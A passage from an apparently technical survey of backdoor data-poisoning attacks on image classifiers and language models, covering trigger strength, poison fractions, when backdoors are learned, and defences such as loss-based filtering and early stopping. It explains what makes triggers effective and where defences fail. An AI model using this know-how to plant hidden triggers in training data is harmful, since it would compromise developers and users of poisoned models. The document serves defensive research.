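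Neither term can exceed the total, so the attack fails on at most a share E_mix/ρ of triggered inputs. With ρ = 10% and E_mix = 1%, it fails on at most 10% of them. A model that learns this mixture well must therefore contain a working backdoor. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Xian and colleagues) proves a version of this for a broad range of losses. Its bound has an extra term for triggered inputs that resemble clean ones, where the two sets of labels conflict.

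Such a model needn't be overfitted in the usual sense, because it can do as well on new samples from the poisoned source as on its training samples. But the guarantee no longer holds when the poison is rare. With ρ = 0.1%, ignoring the trigger adds at most 0.1 percentage points to a model's error rate. This account can therefore explain why models learn backdoors from a few samples only if we also assume that the trigger is easy to learn.

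### Triggers and natural features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that treating poisoned samples as outliers is a mistake. Methods from robust statistics can find outliers because they rely on assumptions about the clean data, such as that it follows a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs, and the paper argues that without one, a trigger is indistinguishable from a feature already in the data.

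They support this with backdoors that look natural. In one experiment, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet without changing the labels. The trained models then tended to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. Some triggers work even when nobody has tampered with the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 models more likely to predict "deer".

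A method that flags a planted square but accepts antlers must therefore assume something about what triggers look like or how they behave. Some defences assume that poisoned samples form a separate cluster inside the network, and others assume that the trigger is small. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

This argument rests on examples and concerns what a detector can distinguish, so it doesn't directly show how networks learn. Still, an ordinary training algorithm has no information about where a pattern came from, so it can't treat the antlers and the planted square differently just because an attacker added the square.

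### Measuring the strength of a feature

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. To define strength, let g(k) be a model's average output on an input with the feature when exactly k other samples with that feature are in the training set. The output here is the margin by which the model favours the input's recorded label. The strength is the effect of adding one more such sample:

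$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k).$$

They estimated this by training 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10, after adding a small red square to 1% of the images and relabelling those images as one class. The more poisoned images a half contained, the more strongly the models' output favoured the attacker's label on other images with the square, but their output on clean images didn't change.

The reasoning behind the assumption is that a successful backdoor must raise the output from low to high as poisoned samples accumulate, so s(k) must be large at some point. And if another feature with the same number of samples were stronger, it would make a better trigger.

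Khaddaj and colleagues use datamodels to find the strongest feature without knowing in advance what it is. A datamodel is a linear formula that predicts a model's output on one image from which images are in its training set. The researchers search for a group of images in which training on some strongly raises the model's output on the others. An exact search would take too long, so they combine the results of many approximate searches.

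They tested the assumption on eight attacks on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-9, a small image network. For each image, they estimated how strongly the trigger feature affected the model's output. In seven of the eight attacks, a randomly chosen poisoned image had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen clean one at least 97% of the time.

The exception was one of the attacks with a 5% poison fraction, where the figure was only 61%. Half of the training set still contained about 1,250 poisoned images, and adding more beyond that did not change the output. When Khaddaj and colleagues used random subsets of 30%, with about 750 poisoned images each, the figure rose to 99%.

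The earlier ridge example with a single trigger feature behaves the same way. With a penalty of c = 10, the first poisoned sample adds 0.09 to the prediction, while the 101st adds 0.0008. The idea that backdoors work because outlying samples have disproportionate influence may therefore hold for the first few samples, but a well-established backdoor doesn't depend on any single poisoned sample.

Backdoor attacks can work even when every poisoned image is correctly labelled. Four of the eight attacks used only such images, and in one of these the model classified 42% of triggered images correctly, compared with 87% of clean ones. But wrong labels help the attacker. At the same poison fraction of 5%, the two attacks that used them reduced accuracy on triggered images to 13% and 11%.

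As a defence, Khaddaj and colleagues removed the images that scored highest in their search, usually the top 10%, and retrained the model. Accuracy on triggered images recovered to between 83% and 85% in all eight settings. The defence required training 100,000 models per setting and discarded many clean images. At a poison fraction of 1.5%, at least 4,250 of the 5,000 removed images were clean.

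This recovery is weaker evidence for their assumption than the direct test. An older defence, which assumes that poisoned samples don't improve accuracy on clean ones, did slightly better in six of the eight settings and much worse in one. All eight attacks used the same data set and architecture, so the trigger may not be the strongest feature with others.

### How poison creates a trigger detector

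Seddik and Seddik express the feature view mathematically. Their clean data consist of two classes, labelled +1 and −1, that form bell-shaped clouds on opposite sides of the origin. The attacker takes a share π of the +1 class, moves those samples a distance α in the trigger direction, and relabels them −1. The classes are equally common, so π = 1% poisons 0.5% of the whole training set.

The model is a single neuron with a linear part and a squared feature:

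$$f(x)=w\cdot x+\frac{\beta}{2}(u\cdot x)^2+c .$$

The direction u determines which feature the neuron squares, and β is the weight on that square. If β is fixed at zero, the model is an ordinary linear classifier, which Seddik and Seddik use to represent lazy training. In the feature-learning case, u points in the direction that best detects the trigger, and training sets β along with the other weights. The loss is squared error.

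The squared feature doesn't help classify clean data. The two classes are mirror images of each other, so the square has the same distribution in both, and training sets β to zero. Poisoned samples lie far out in the trigger direction, where the square is large, and they all have the label −1. Adding them to the training set means that a negative β reduces the training error, because it pushes inputs with a large square towards −1, and the squared feature then acts as a trigger detector.

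Let A be the trigger strength in units of the noise in the data, and let S be the distance of each class mean from the origin in the same units. Suppose that the trigger direction is unrelated to the difference between the classes. For small π, the two parts of the neuron change the score of a triggered input by about

$$-q\,\pi A^2\ \ \text{(linear part)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad -\frac{q}{2}\,\pi A^4\ \ \text{(squared part)},\qquad q=\frac{1+2S^2}{2(1+S^2)} .$$

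In the linear part, the poisoned samples create a weight proportional to πA, and a triggered input multiplies it by A again, so the effect grows as A². In the squared part, the feature has a value of about A², so the weight is proportional to πA². A triggered input multiplies that weight by about A², so the effect grows as A⁴. The two effects are equal when A² = 2, and the squared part has the larger effect for stronger triggers.

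### How strong the trigger has to be

To keep the attack success rate constant as the poison gets rarer, the attacker has to keep πA² constant in the linear case and πA⁴ constant with feature learning. The required trigger strength is therefore

$$\alpha\propto\pi^{-1/2}\ \ \text{without feature learning},\qquad \alpha\propto\pi^{-1/4}\ \ \text{with it.}$$

With one-hundredth as many poisoned samples, the trigger must be 10 times as strong (√100) in the linear model but only about 3.2 times as strong (100^(1/4)) in the feature-learning model.

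Seddik and Seddik also derive formulas for the attack success rate when π is very small. With S = 1.5, which gives a clean accuracy of 93%, an attack success rate of 50% requires these values of A:

| Poisoned share of the source class | Linear model | With feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.8 | 4.1 |
| 0.01% | 118 | 12.9 |

The highest possible attack success rate here approaches 98.5% with or without feature learning, but feature learning lets the attack reach it with less poisoning. In both cases, a small π has almost no effect on clean accuracy.

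*A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (Granziol and Flynn, 2025) supports the first exponent. In its analysis of linear regression with almost no penalty, the average effect of a trigger depends only on α²θ, where α is the trigger's strength and θ is the fraction of samples that are poisoned. Here too, an attacker with one hundredth as many poisoned samples needs a trigger 10 times as strong for the same average effect.

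Seddik and Seddik tested their theory on synthetic data and on pairs of classes from three image datasets: 3 against 8 in MNIST, pullovers against coats in Fashion-MNIST, and ships against birds in CIFAR-10. Their fitted exponents were close to −1/4 and −1/2 on all four datasets. The table gives results for π = 1%, with feature learning first and the linear model second.

| Data | Clean accuracy | Attack success, α = 1 | Attack success, α = 5 |
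|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 93% / 93% | 8% / 8% | 70% / 33% |
| MNIST | 97% / 85% | 97% / 15% | 100% / 59% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 97% / 94% | 95% / 7% | 99% / 25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 71% / 66% | 53% / 33% | 99% / 42% |

The MNIST result at α = 1, 97% attack success against 15%, isn't a clean comparison because the feature-learning model was also 12 percentage points more accurate on clean data. The theory predicts almost equal clean accuracy, so something other than the trigger detector must differ between the two models. Fashion-MNIST is better evidence, since the gap in attack success is larger and clean accuracy differs by only 3 percentage points. On the synthetic data, the weak trigger gave no measurable difference, which fits the formula because the detector adds little when A is small.

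### What the neuron leaves out

A single neuron with one squared feature is much simpler than a deep network. The theory also assumes Gaussian data, squared error and an unlimited training set. Even for the image datasets, the training points were drawn from Gaussian distributions with the same means and covariances as the images. However, Seddik and Seddik also trained a neural network both with fixed features and with feature learning, and the backdoor needed a weaker trigger with feature learning at every poison fraction they tried.

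A more important idealization is that the theory fixes u in the best direction for detecting the trigger, while a real network would have to learn that direction. When u was trained together with the other weights, with π = 10%, the learned direction had 95% of the greatest possible overlap with the trigger at A = 4 and 64% at A = 16. In both cases, the attack success rate was within 3 percentage points of the highest that any direction could give.

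Partial overlap is often enough for the detector to beat the linear route. According to their analysis, the overlap must exceed roughly π^(1/4) of its maximum, which is 32% for π = 1% and 10% for π = 0.01%. The rarer the poison, the less precisely the network has to learn the direction. A random direction among 784 pixels would typically have an overlap of about 1/√784, or 3.6%, so a network with fixed random features would miss the trigger.

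Seddik and Seddik suggest that this helps explain why a nearly constant number of poisoned documents can backdoor large language models. Under their formula, however, a trigger of fixed strength still requires poisoning a fixed fraction of the training data.

Because the detector squares the feature, it would also react to a strong pattern opposite to the trigger, even if that pattern never appeared in training. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes something similar in deep networks. Poisoned training creates a region of feature space where inputs get the attacker's label, and patterns other than the trigger can move an input there. This is easier to explain if the network has learned a general feature than if it has only stored the poisoned samples.

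### Whether being an outlier gives a sample influence

If backdoors worked because poisoned samples are outliers, moving those samples further from the clean data should strengthen the attack. The peak that Flynn and colleagues found with a fixed test trigger shows that this can fail. For squared error, they prove that the weight a regularized linear model puts on the trigger direction is approximately

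$$h(\alpha)=\frac{K\alpha}{B+C\alpha^2},$$

where α is the strength of the training trigger and K, B and C are positive constants that depend on the penalty, the poison fraction and the clean data. The result holds for large data sets with many features when the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes.

The weight is largest when the training strength α is √(B/C). At r times that strength, the weight is 2r/(1 + r²) of its maximum. This is 80% at twice the best strength, 47% at four times and 20% at ten times. When poison is rare, C is roughly proportional to the poison fraction, so quadrupling the number of poisoned samples roughly halves the best training strength.

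If the test trigger has strength α_test, the attack success rate is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha_{\text{test}}\,h(\alpha)-h_\mu(\alpha)}{\sigma}\right).$$

h_μ measures how strongly the model responds to the true difference between the classes, σ is the spread of its scores, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. As the training trigger gets stronger, h eventually falls and h_μ keeps rising, and both changes weaken the attack.

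The mechanism is easiest to see with logistic loss. Each sample changes the weights in proportion to the slope of its loss times its feature vector. A poisoned sample with a very strong trigger gets a high score for the attacker's label even if the trigger's weight is small. The slope of its loss is then close to zero, so the sample has almost no further effect on the weights. Flynn and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and losses of this type, the whole classifier approaches the one that would be learned from clean data alone as α grows without limit.

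Their ResNet-18 experiment varied the training trigger from 0 to 1.5 against a test trigger of 0.5 and showed the same peak. The theory makes no numerical prediction for a deep network, so the experiment confirms only the shape of the curve.

Distant samples can still do harm despite these results, because the effect of a test trigger that matches the training trigger keeps growing as the trigger gets larger. In the linear regression that Granziol and Flynn analyse, with almost no penalty and a poison fraction of 1%, raising the training trigger from 10 to 30 increases the effect of a matching test trigger from 1 to 1.8. But the effect of a test trigger that stays at 10 falls from 1 to 0.6.

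An attacker who controls the digital input can benefit from very unusual poisoned samples, as in the one-sample attack of Peinemann and colleagues. An attacker who has to use a small sticker may do better with less unusual ones. The overfitting hypothesis is right that an unusual input can give a sample influence, but the sample must also be hard enough to fit that it keeps changing the weights during training.

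### The best direction for a trigger

A trigger's direction matters as well as its strength. For bell-shaped data and a trigger of fixed length, Wang and colleagues prove that the best direction is the one in which the clean data vary least. A shift in that direction separates triggered inputs from clean ones most clearly, so the model can label the two groups differently with little conflict.

They call an attack successful if the poisoned model's error on both clean and triggered inputs shrinks as fast as a clean model's error on clean inputs. If the data vary in every direction, the trigger's length must be at least of order √(ln n), where n is the number of training samples. Going from a thousand samples to a million increases this minimum by a factor of only √2.

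Wang and colleagues also varied the brightness of a corner patch at a poison fraction of 5%, using the same patch in training and testing. As its pixel value rose from 1 to 30 on a scale of 0 to 255, a ResNet's attack success rate rose from 72% to 99% on MNIST and from 51% to 99% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy also rose, from 82% to 99% on MNIST and from 82% to 93% on CIFAR-10. Attack success did not peak and then fall, because the test trigger brightened along with the training trigger.

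Flynn and colleagues also conclude that backdoor attacks work best when the trigger lies in a direction in which the data vary little. In their formula, for example, if data are plentiful with a variance of 1 in every direction, class means are one unit from the origin, the penalty is 0.5 and the poison fraction is 5%, the weight on the trigger peaks at a training strength of 5.5. If the variance along the trigger is only 0.1, the weight peaks at 3.5 and the peak is 58% higher. In another ResNet-18 experiment, they tried triggers of equal length in 20 directions, from those in which the images vary most to those in which they vary least. The attack worked best in the low-variance directions.

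Seddik and Seddik's formula implies that a trigger is easier for the attacker to use in a direction where the data vary little, although they write the opposite. The formula measures the trigger in units of noise, so a trigger of a given length has a greater effect where there is less noise. In their experiments, they placed the trigger in the direction of greatest variance, which is the hardest one for the attacker according to the formula.

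Backdoors work better when the trigger lies along directions in which the clean data varies little, and this is consistent with both views. Triggered inputs stand out most along these directions, which makes them outliers relative to the clean data and also makes the trigger a clear and reliable feature. Poisoned samples can therefore be outliers as a group and still share a pattern that is easy to learn.

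### The reply from the overfitting hypothesis

A supporter of the overfitting hypothesis can accept that the trigger is a feature and reply that only a flexible enough model can represent it. For example, a linear classifier can't learn to swap two classes from a single patch. Let s be +1 or −1 for the true class, and let t be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Adding the product st to the model's features makes it flexible enough to represent the backdoor, because the score s − 2st gives the true class without the trigger and the opposite class with it.

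A similar reply applies to the results of Seddik and Seddik. Their feature-learning neuron has a squared term and a direction that adapts to the data, while the linear classifier has neither. Their comparison therefore reflects the effects of both a more flexible model and feature learning. Wang and colleagues also assume a model with "sufficient expressiveness" when they explain how it can learn the labels of both clean and triggered inputs.

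But extra flexibility helps the attacker only if it lets the model respond to the trigger. Seddik and Seddik show that a neuron with a squared term and a fixed random direction behaves almost like a linear classifier when there are many input dimensions. It has one more trained weight than the linear model but is hardly better at detecting the trigger.

A simpler attack that sends every triggered input to one class works even on a linear classifier, as the corner-pixel example showed. For such attacks, a model may need only enough flexibility to represent the trigger, and any more may make little difference. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, found that networks with higher clean accuracy also tended to learn the backdoor more strongly. This could reflect either greater flexibility or a better ability to learn features in general.

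The two accounts differ more clearly on how quickly a network learns poisoned samples. Wu and colleagues report that networks usually learn them faster than clean ones, as the feature view predicts, but not when the trigger is a very small patch.

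## Whether backdoors are learned early or late in training

If poisoned samples are overfitted outliers, a network should fit them only after learning the patterns that many samples share. If the trigger is instead a strong feature, the network should learn it within the first few passes over the data.

A small calculation shows what the order depends on. Suppose a linear model learns by many small gradient steps on squared error. A share ρ of the training samples contain only the trigger, with strength a, and the rest contain only a natural feature, with strength b. Let t be proportional to the learning rate times the number of steps. The fractions of the original error that remain at time t are

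$$e^{-\rho a^2t}\ \ \text{(trigger)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad e^{-(1-\rho)b^2t}\ \ \text{(natural feature)}.$$

The model learns the trigger first if ρa² > (1 − ρ)b², where ρ is the poison fraction, a is the strength of the trigger and b is the strength of the natural feature. The trigger therefore has to be more than 3 times as strong as the natural feature at a poison fraction of 10%, and about 10 times as strong at 1%. If both have a strength of 1 and the poison fraction is 1%, then by t = 5 the model's error has fallen by 99% on the natural feature but only 5% on the trigger. Stopping training at that point would preserve performance on the task and prevent most of the backdoor.

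The trigger in this example is an ordinary but rare feature, so learning a backdoor late is weak evidence of overfitting. Learning one early is stronger evidence against overfitting, because a network shouldn't begin by memorizing outliers.

### Poisoned images that networks fit first

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, measured the training loss on clean and poisoned images separately. They trained a small image network, WideResNet-16-1, on CIFAR-10 under nine attacks, each with a poison fraction of 10%. In all nine, the loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones during the first few epochs. In six, the loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs.

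These results favour the view that the trigger is an easy feature to learn, because a network that had to memorize thousands of poisoned images one by one would be unlikely to finish before it had learned the ordinary ones. *DLP* (2024) found the same early lead in training accuracy for two attacks, one with false labels and one with correct labels.

Li and colleagues also found that the loss fell faster at higher poison fractions and in stronger attacks. They argue that an attack can't work well unless its trigger is easy to learn. But the loss didn't always fall faster in stronger attacks. Of the three slower attacks, one had the lowest attack success rate of the nine, 88.5%, but the other two were above 99%.

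### A defence based on early learning

Li and colleagues turned this early lead into a defence with two stages. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, they replace each sample's loss ℓ with

$$\operatorname{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\,\ell,\qquad \gamma=0.5 .$$

When a sample's loss drops below 0.5, training flips the sign of that loss in the objective, which pushes the loss back up. A loss of 0.5 means the network gives the recorded label a probability of about 61%. Clean images tend to stay near this level, while the loss on many poisoned images falls so fast that it ends up well below 0.5. After epoch 20, the defender sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss.

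In the second stage, the defender trains the network to minimize its average loss on the remaining images minus its average loss on the images set aside, so it learns to stop giving the set-aside images the attacker's label. On CIFAR-10, the defender sets aside about 500 images, so at least 4,500 of the 5,000 poisoned images stay in the ordinary training data. The method can still work because all the poisoned images share a target label, and breaking the link between the trigger and that label on a few of them weakens it for the rest.

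| Data set | Attacks | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, defended | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 97.7% | 7.7% | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 5 | 99.4% | 7.3% | 96.8% | 95.3% |
| ImageNet subset | 4 | 99.6% | 6.0% | 85.5% | 86.9% |

These figures are averages over attacks. One CIFAR-10 attack still succeeded 30% of the time, and an attack that blends a second picture into the whole image still succeeded 16% to 25% of the time. Li and colleagues suspect that such blends look like artifacts that occur naturally in clean photographs.

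The defence needs only some of the poisoned images to be among the easiest samples. Without the adjusted loss, low loss at epoch 20 identified poisoned images poorly, because the network had also fitted many clean images by then. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), which builds on the same idea, also notes that some clean samples end training with losses as low as those of poisoned ones. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), a defence that relies on quickly learning the backdoor reduced clean accuracy somewhat when only 1% of the data was poisoned. The paper attributes this to weak backdoors being hard to distinguish from easily learned natural features.

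### Language models that learn the task first

Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*, found the opposite order. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model already trained on general text, to classify film reviews, news articles and offensive posts. One attack inserted meaningless words such as "cf", and another rewrote sentences into a particular grammatical structure.

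When the triggers were inserted words, accuracy on film reviews rose before the attack success rate did. Early in training, the model's internal representations of negative reviews containing a trigger word were nearly the same as those of ordinary negative reviews. By the end, the poisoned reviews had formed four clusters, one for each trigger word.

Zhu and colleagues call the early period moderate fitting and the later one overfitting. They tried to keep the model in the early period by training for fewer epochs, lowering the learning rate or reducing trainable capacity. The table shows results on film reviews for two more attacks, one that inserts a fixed sentence and one that rewrites the review in the style of the Bible.

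| Change in training | Inserted sentence: attack success | Inserted sentence: clean accuracy | Bible style: attack success | Bible style: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 epochs to 1 | 100% → 35% | 94.6% → 90.8% | 87% → 62% | 94.3% → 93.8% |
| Learning rate 0.00002 to 0.0000005 | 100% → 61% | 94.8% → 91.6% | 86% → 42% | 94.2% → 91.8% |
| Bottleneck 32 to 1 | 100% → 42% | 94.6% → 92.8% | 86% → 61% | 94.7% → 91.4% |

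All three changes weakened the backdoor and modestly reduced accuracy, but none removed the backdoor. Fewer epochs and lower learning rates had little effect on the grammatical trigger in news articles, perhaps because the rewriting altered those texts so much that the trigger was easy to learn.

They limited capacity with the bottleneck in the last row. They froze the language model and trained a small set of added weights, which a second network generated from a short list of numbers. The bottleneck is the length of that list. In one test with inserted words, shortening the list from 32 numbers to 4 reduced the attack success rate from 97% to 8%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.5% to 93.7%.

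This looks like good evidence that limited capacity prevents backdoors, but the bottleneck limits capacity less than it seems to. Suppose the list is h and the added weights are V = Ph, where training adjusts both P and h. Even if h is a single nonzero number, some P gives any desired V, so the model can still represent the same functions. What changes is the speed of training. If g is the gradient with respect to V and η is the learning rate, a small gradient step on P changes V by

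$$\Delta V=-\eta\,\lVert h\rVert^2 g .$$

A shorter list usually has a smaller sum of squares, so V changes more slowly. A narrow bottleneck may therefore work largely as a low learning rate does, by leaving the backdoor only partly learned when training ends.

### Instruction-tuned models

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, also found that the model learned the backdoor late in training. They fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters to follow instructions, using about 500 samples from each of ten tasks. They poisoned the data by adding 100 negative texts that mentioned James Bond but were labeled positive. They tested the model on thirteen other tasks and counted how often it labeled negative texts about James Bond as positive.

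The attack success rate rose most after three to six epochs, while accuracy on ordinary validation data rose much sooner. Stopping after two epochs instead of ten lowered the attack success rate from 92.8% to 21.4% and reduced validation accuracy by 4.5%. Training for ten epochs at a tenth of the learning rate gave an attack success rate of 29.9% and reduced validation accuracy by 8.0%.

Wan and colleagues describe the poisoned samples as outliers that take longer to learn, but they had also picked them to be hard. They chose texts that mention the trigger often and that another model scored as strongly negative, then labeled them positive. A model that can already classify sentiment starts with a high loss on such samples.

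Their filtering defence removes the samples with the highest loss, the reverse of the defence by Li and colleagues. After two epochs, removing the top 6.3% caught half of the poisoned samples, and retraining on the rest cut the attack success rate to 35.2%. After six epochs, catching half of them would have required removing 53.2% of the data, which is no better than removing samples at random. A defender therefore has to know whether the model learns the backdoor early or late to decide whether to remove the samples with the highest or the lowest loss, and has to measure the loss at the right time.

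### How the amount of poison affects the order

The same models can learn a backdoor early or late in training, depending on how much of the data is poisoned. In *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the clearest evidence of this. They fine-tuned three pretrained models to summarize Java functions, using 10,000 samples, with a line of harmless code as the trigger. When 5% of the samples were poisoned, the attack success rate was above 99% after one epoch. When only five samples (0.05%) were poisoned, the rate in two of the models averaged below 0.01% during the first three epochs and then rose significantly.

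Epochs can be a misleading measure of time here, because a model trains on 500 poisoned samples in one epoch at the higher fraction but only 15 in three epochs at the lower one. The third model, CodeT5+, learned the backdoor late relative to the main task, but from very few examples. With a fixed trigger, its attack success rate was above 90% at epoch 4, after at most 20 exposures to poisoned samples.

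In the linear example, the error on the trigger depends on ρt, which is proportional to the number of poisoned samples the model has seen. The code experiments are consistent with this. At a poison fraction of 0.01%, attacks on CodeT5 and CodeT5+ failed with 10,000 training samples (one poisoned) but worked with 200,000 (20 poisoned).

Cinà and colleagues found that increasing training from 10 to 50 epochs helped the attacker at a poison fraction of 5% but hardly at all at 15%. The amount of poison could also explain this difference, since at 15% the network had probably learned most of what it could about the trigger by epoch 10.

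More clean data can sometimes help a model learn a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a model instructed to answer in German wrote sequences of numbers. A second model trained on a few thousand of these sequences still answered in English. But when the training data also contained sequences the first model had written without the German instruction, the second model learned to answer in German to prompts containing the name "Michael", which marked the poisoned samples. The linear example can't produce this effect because it treats the clean and poisoned samples as independent.

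### Trigger strength, pretraining and labels

*Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) tested trigger strength by adding cover samples, which contain the trigger but keep their true labels, making the trigger a less reliable guide to the attacker's label. The model tended to learn the poisoned samples first without cover samples and the clean samples first with them.

The type of trigger also matters in text. He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *SEEP*, fine-tuned BERT, another pretrained language model, for three epochs with a poison fraction of 20%. They recorded how confident the model was in each sample's label throughout training and removed the samples with the highest average confidence. On film reviews, this reduced the success rate of a sentence-insertion attack from 100% to 4.1%, but an attack that replaces words with synonyms still succeeded 95.6% of the time.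 He and colleagues suggest that the model needs longer to connect the synonyms with the attacker's label. The method of Li and colleagues was also unreliable on text, nearly eliminating some backdoors but having no effect on others, including all four on a set of offensive posts.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Li and colleagues because of pretraining. A pretrained network already extracts useful natural features, which corresponds to a larger b in the linear example. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned VGG16, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, on poisoned CIFAR-10 images. When the trigger was a patch and the learning rate was low, the network mostly learned the ordinary task first. But fewer epochs and a lower learning rate didn't protect it when the trigger was blended into the whole image.

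This experiment differs from Li and colleagues' in both pretraining and learning rate, so it doesn't show how much either contributes. In the linear example, a lower learning rate slows both kinds of learning equally, which would make their order easier to see but wouldn't change it.

In *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) study training with few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. They too argue that the link between trigger and label is weaker when a model can easily learn the natural features. They suggest that the trigger and the natural features may compete early in training. If so, pretraining should give the natural features an advantage.

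*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that earlier fine-tuning can also affect whether a model learns a backdoor. After a period of clean fine-tuning, 20 poisoned samples were too few to create a backdoor. But when the model learned a backdoor from 20 samples first, the same clean fine-tuning didn't completely remove it. The less clean fine-tuning came first, the fewer poisoned samples the attacker needed afterward.

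Pretraining alone doesn't determine whether a backdoor is learned early or late, since the pretrained code models learned one within one epoch when there was enough poisoned data. In *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) build on earlier evidence that backdoors in large language models converge faster than the ordinary task. They attribute this to the backdoor's simplicity, because it maps many different inputs to one response.

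Whether the poisoned samples have false labels seems to matter less for timing, although the evidence is limited. Li and colleagues tested two attacks on CIFAR-10 that are designed to keep correct labels. The loss on the poisoned images was near zero after two epochs in one attack but took longer to fall that far in the other. Wan and colleagues found that 100 correctly labelled samples gave a lower final attack success rate than 100 mislabelled ones (55.6% against 92.8%), but this does not show which the model learned sooner. None of these experiments changed only the labels and then compared the order of learning.

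### Late learning without overfitting

Zhu and colleagues also ran an experiment without any poison, training RoBERTa to classify a mix of 6,920 film reviews and 464 news articles. Cutting training from ten epochs to one reduced accuracy by about 1 percentage point on the reviews and 9 on the news articles. Lowering the learning rate from 0.000005 to 0.0000005 reduced accuracy by 2 points on the reviews and 24 on the news articles.

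The news articles had correct labels and belonged to a genuine task, so the model could learn them without overfitting. It learned them late because they were a small part of the data. The late backdoors in RoBERTa could have the same cause, particularly since they worked on new test sentences. A model that had only memorized the poisoned samples would not be expected to respond to the trigger in other sentences.

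In the code models, overfitting may have weakened the backdoor. With five poisoned samples and a fixed trigger, the attack success rate on CodeT5+ fell steadily from over 90% at epoch 4 to about 25% at epoch 10. CodeT5 showed a similar decline after epoch 7 with a trigger whose wording varied. Wang, Yang and colleagues think the models began to memorize the five complete samples and stopped relying on the trigger those samples shared. They didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, stopping early could sometimes leave a model with a stronger backdoor than training to the end.

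## Whether regularization weakens a backdoor, and what bias and variance explain

Stopping training early can leave a backdoor only partly learned, but further training may complete it. A regularization penalty has a more lasting effect because it changes which function the model converges to. Cinà and colleagues found that strong penalties protected simple classifiers, but other work finds that a stronger penalty can make an attack more successful. These results can both be right because a penalty shrinks the effects of the trigger and the natural features as well as the noise in the prediction, and the outcome depends on which shrinks fastest.

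### How many poisoned samples a penalty can offset

In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, Granziol (2026) calculates how a penalty affects a group of identical poisoned samples, using kernel ridge regression as a stand-in for very wide neural networks. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each training sample's coefficient by that sample's similarity to the input and adds up the results.

The attacker plants m copies of one input with the label y in a training set of n samples. Suppose that every input has a similarity of 1 to itself and that the clean samples have a negligible effect on triggered inputs. All the copies then get the same coefficient a, and the ridge equations reduce to

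$$ma+n\lambda a=y,\qquad\text{so}\qquad a=\frac{y}{n\lambda+m}.$$

If a triggered test input has similarity k₀ to the copies, its prediction shifts by

$$\Delta f=k_0\,y\,\frac{m}{n\lambda+m}.$$

The earlier ridge example, with a feature that only poisoned samples have, gave the same kind of formula. The table shows the shift for 10,000 training samples, a label of 1 and a test input identical to the poisoned one.

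| Penalty | 10 poisoned samples | 100 poisoned samples |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| λ = 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

The shift reaches half its limit when m equals nλ, so with a stronger penalty the attacker needs proportionally more poisoned samples to get that far. But the limit is k₀y, which doesn't depend on λ, so a penalty doesn't rule out a backdoor. A defender who doesn't know m can't tell whether the penalty is strong enough.

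The formula also shows when the poison fraction matters and when the absolute number does. If θ = m/n is the poison fraction, the shift is proportional to θ/(λ + θ). If the developer keeps λ constant as the data set grows, the attacker must poison a constant fraction of it to cause the same shift. But a larger data set usually needs a smaller λ, because label noise has less effect on the fit. If the developer keeps nλ at 10, then 100 poisoned samples cause a shift of 0.91 whether the data set has ten thousand samples or ten million.

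Widening a Gaussian kernel can help the attacker, as an earlier example showed. With a kernel of width ℓ, a triggered input at distance r from the poisoned samples has similarity k₀ = exp(−r²/2ℓ²) to them. A larger ℓ increases k₀, which raises the limit the attack can reach.

The formula's main weakness is its assumption about the clean samples. A picture of a cat with a trigger in the corner still looks like a cat, so the clean cat pictures pull the model's prediction for it towards the right answer. A shift of 0.5 doesn't change the predicted class if the score would otherwise have been −0.9.

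### A backdoor appears as bias

Bias and variance describe how a method's predictions behave over many possible training sets. Suppose the attacker adds the same kind of poison to whichever training set the developer collects. The poison moves the average prediction on triggered inputs, and sampling noise spreads the individual predictions around that average. If the true value is −1 and the poisoned models predict 0.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the squared bias is 3.24 and the variance is 0.01.

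A backdoored model's bias depends on which labels count as true. A flexible model can match the labels of the poisoned source closely, so it has low bias relative to that source. Those labels are wrong on triggered inputs, so the same model has a large bias there relative to the truth. Overfitting usually goes with high variance and low bias, so this large bias seems to conflict with the overfitting hypothesis, but the conflict comes partly from the choice of labels. Flexibility can still matter, because a rigid model may be unable to change its answers on triggered inputs without also changing them on clean ones.

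Classification depends only on which side of the boundary a score falls. If scores on triggered inputs are roughly normally distributed, with mean μ in the attacker's favour and standard deviation σ, then

$$\text{attack success rate}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

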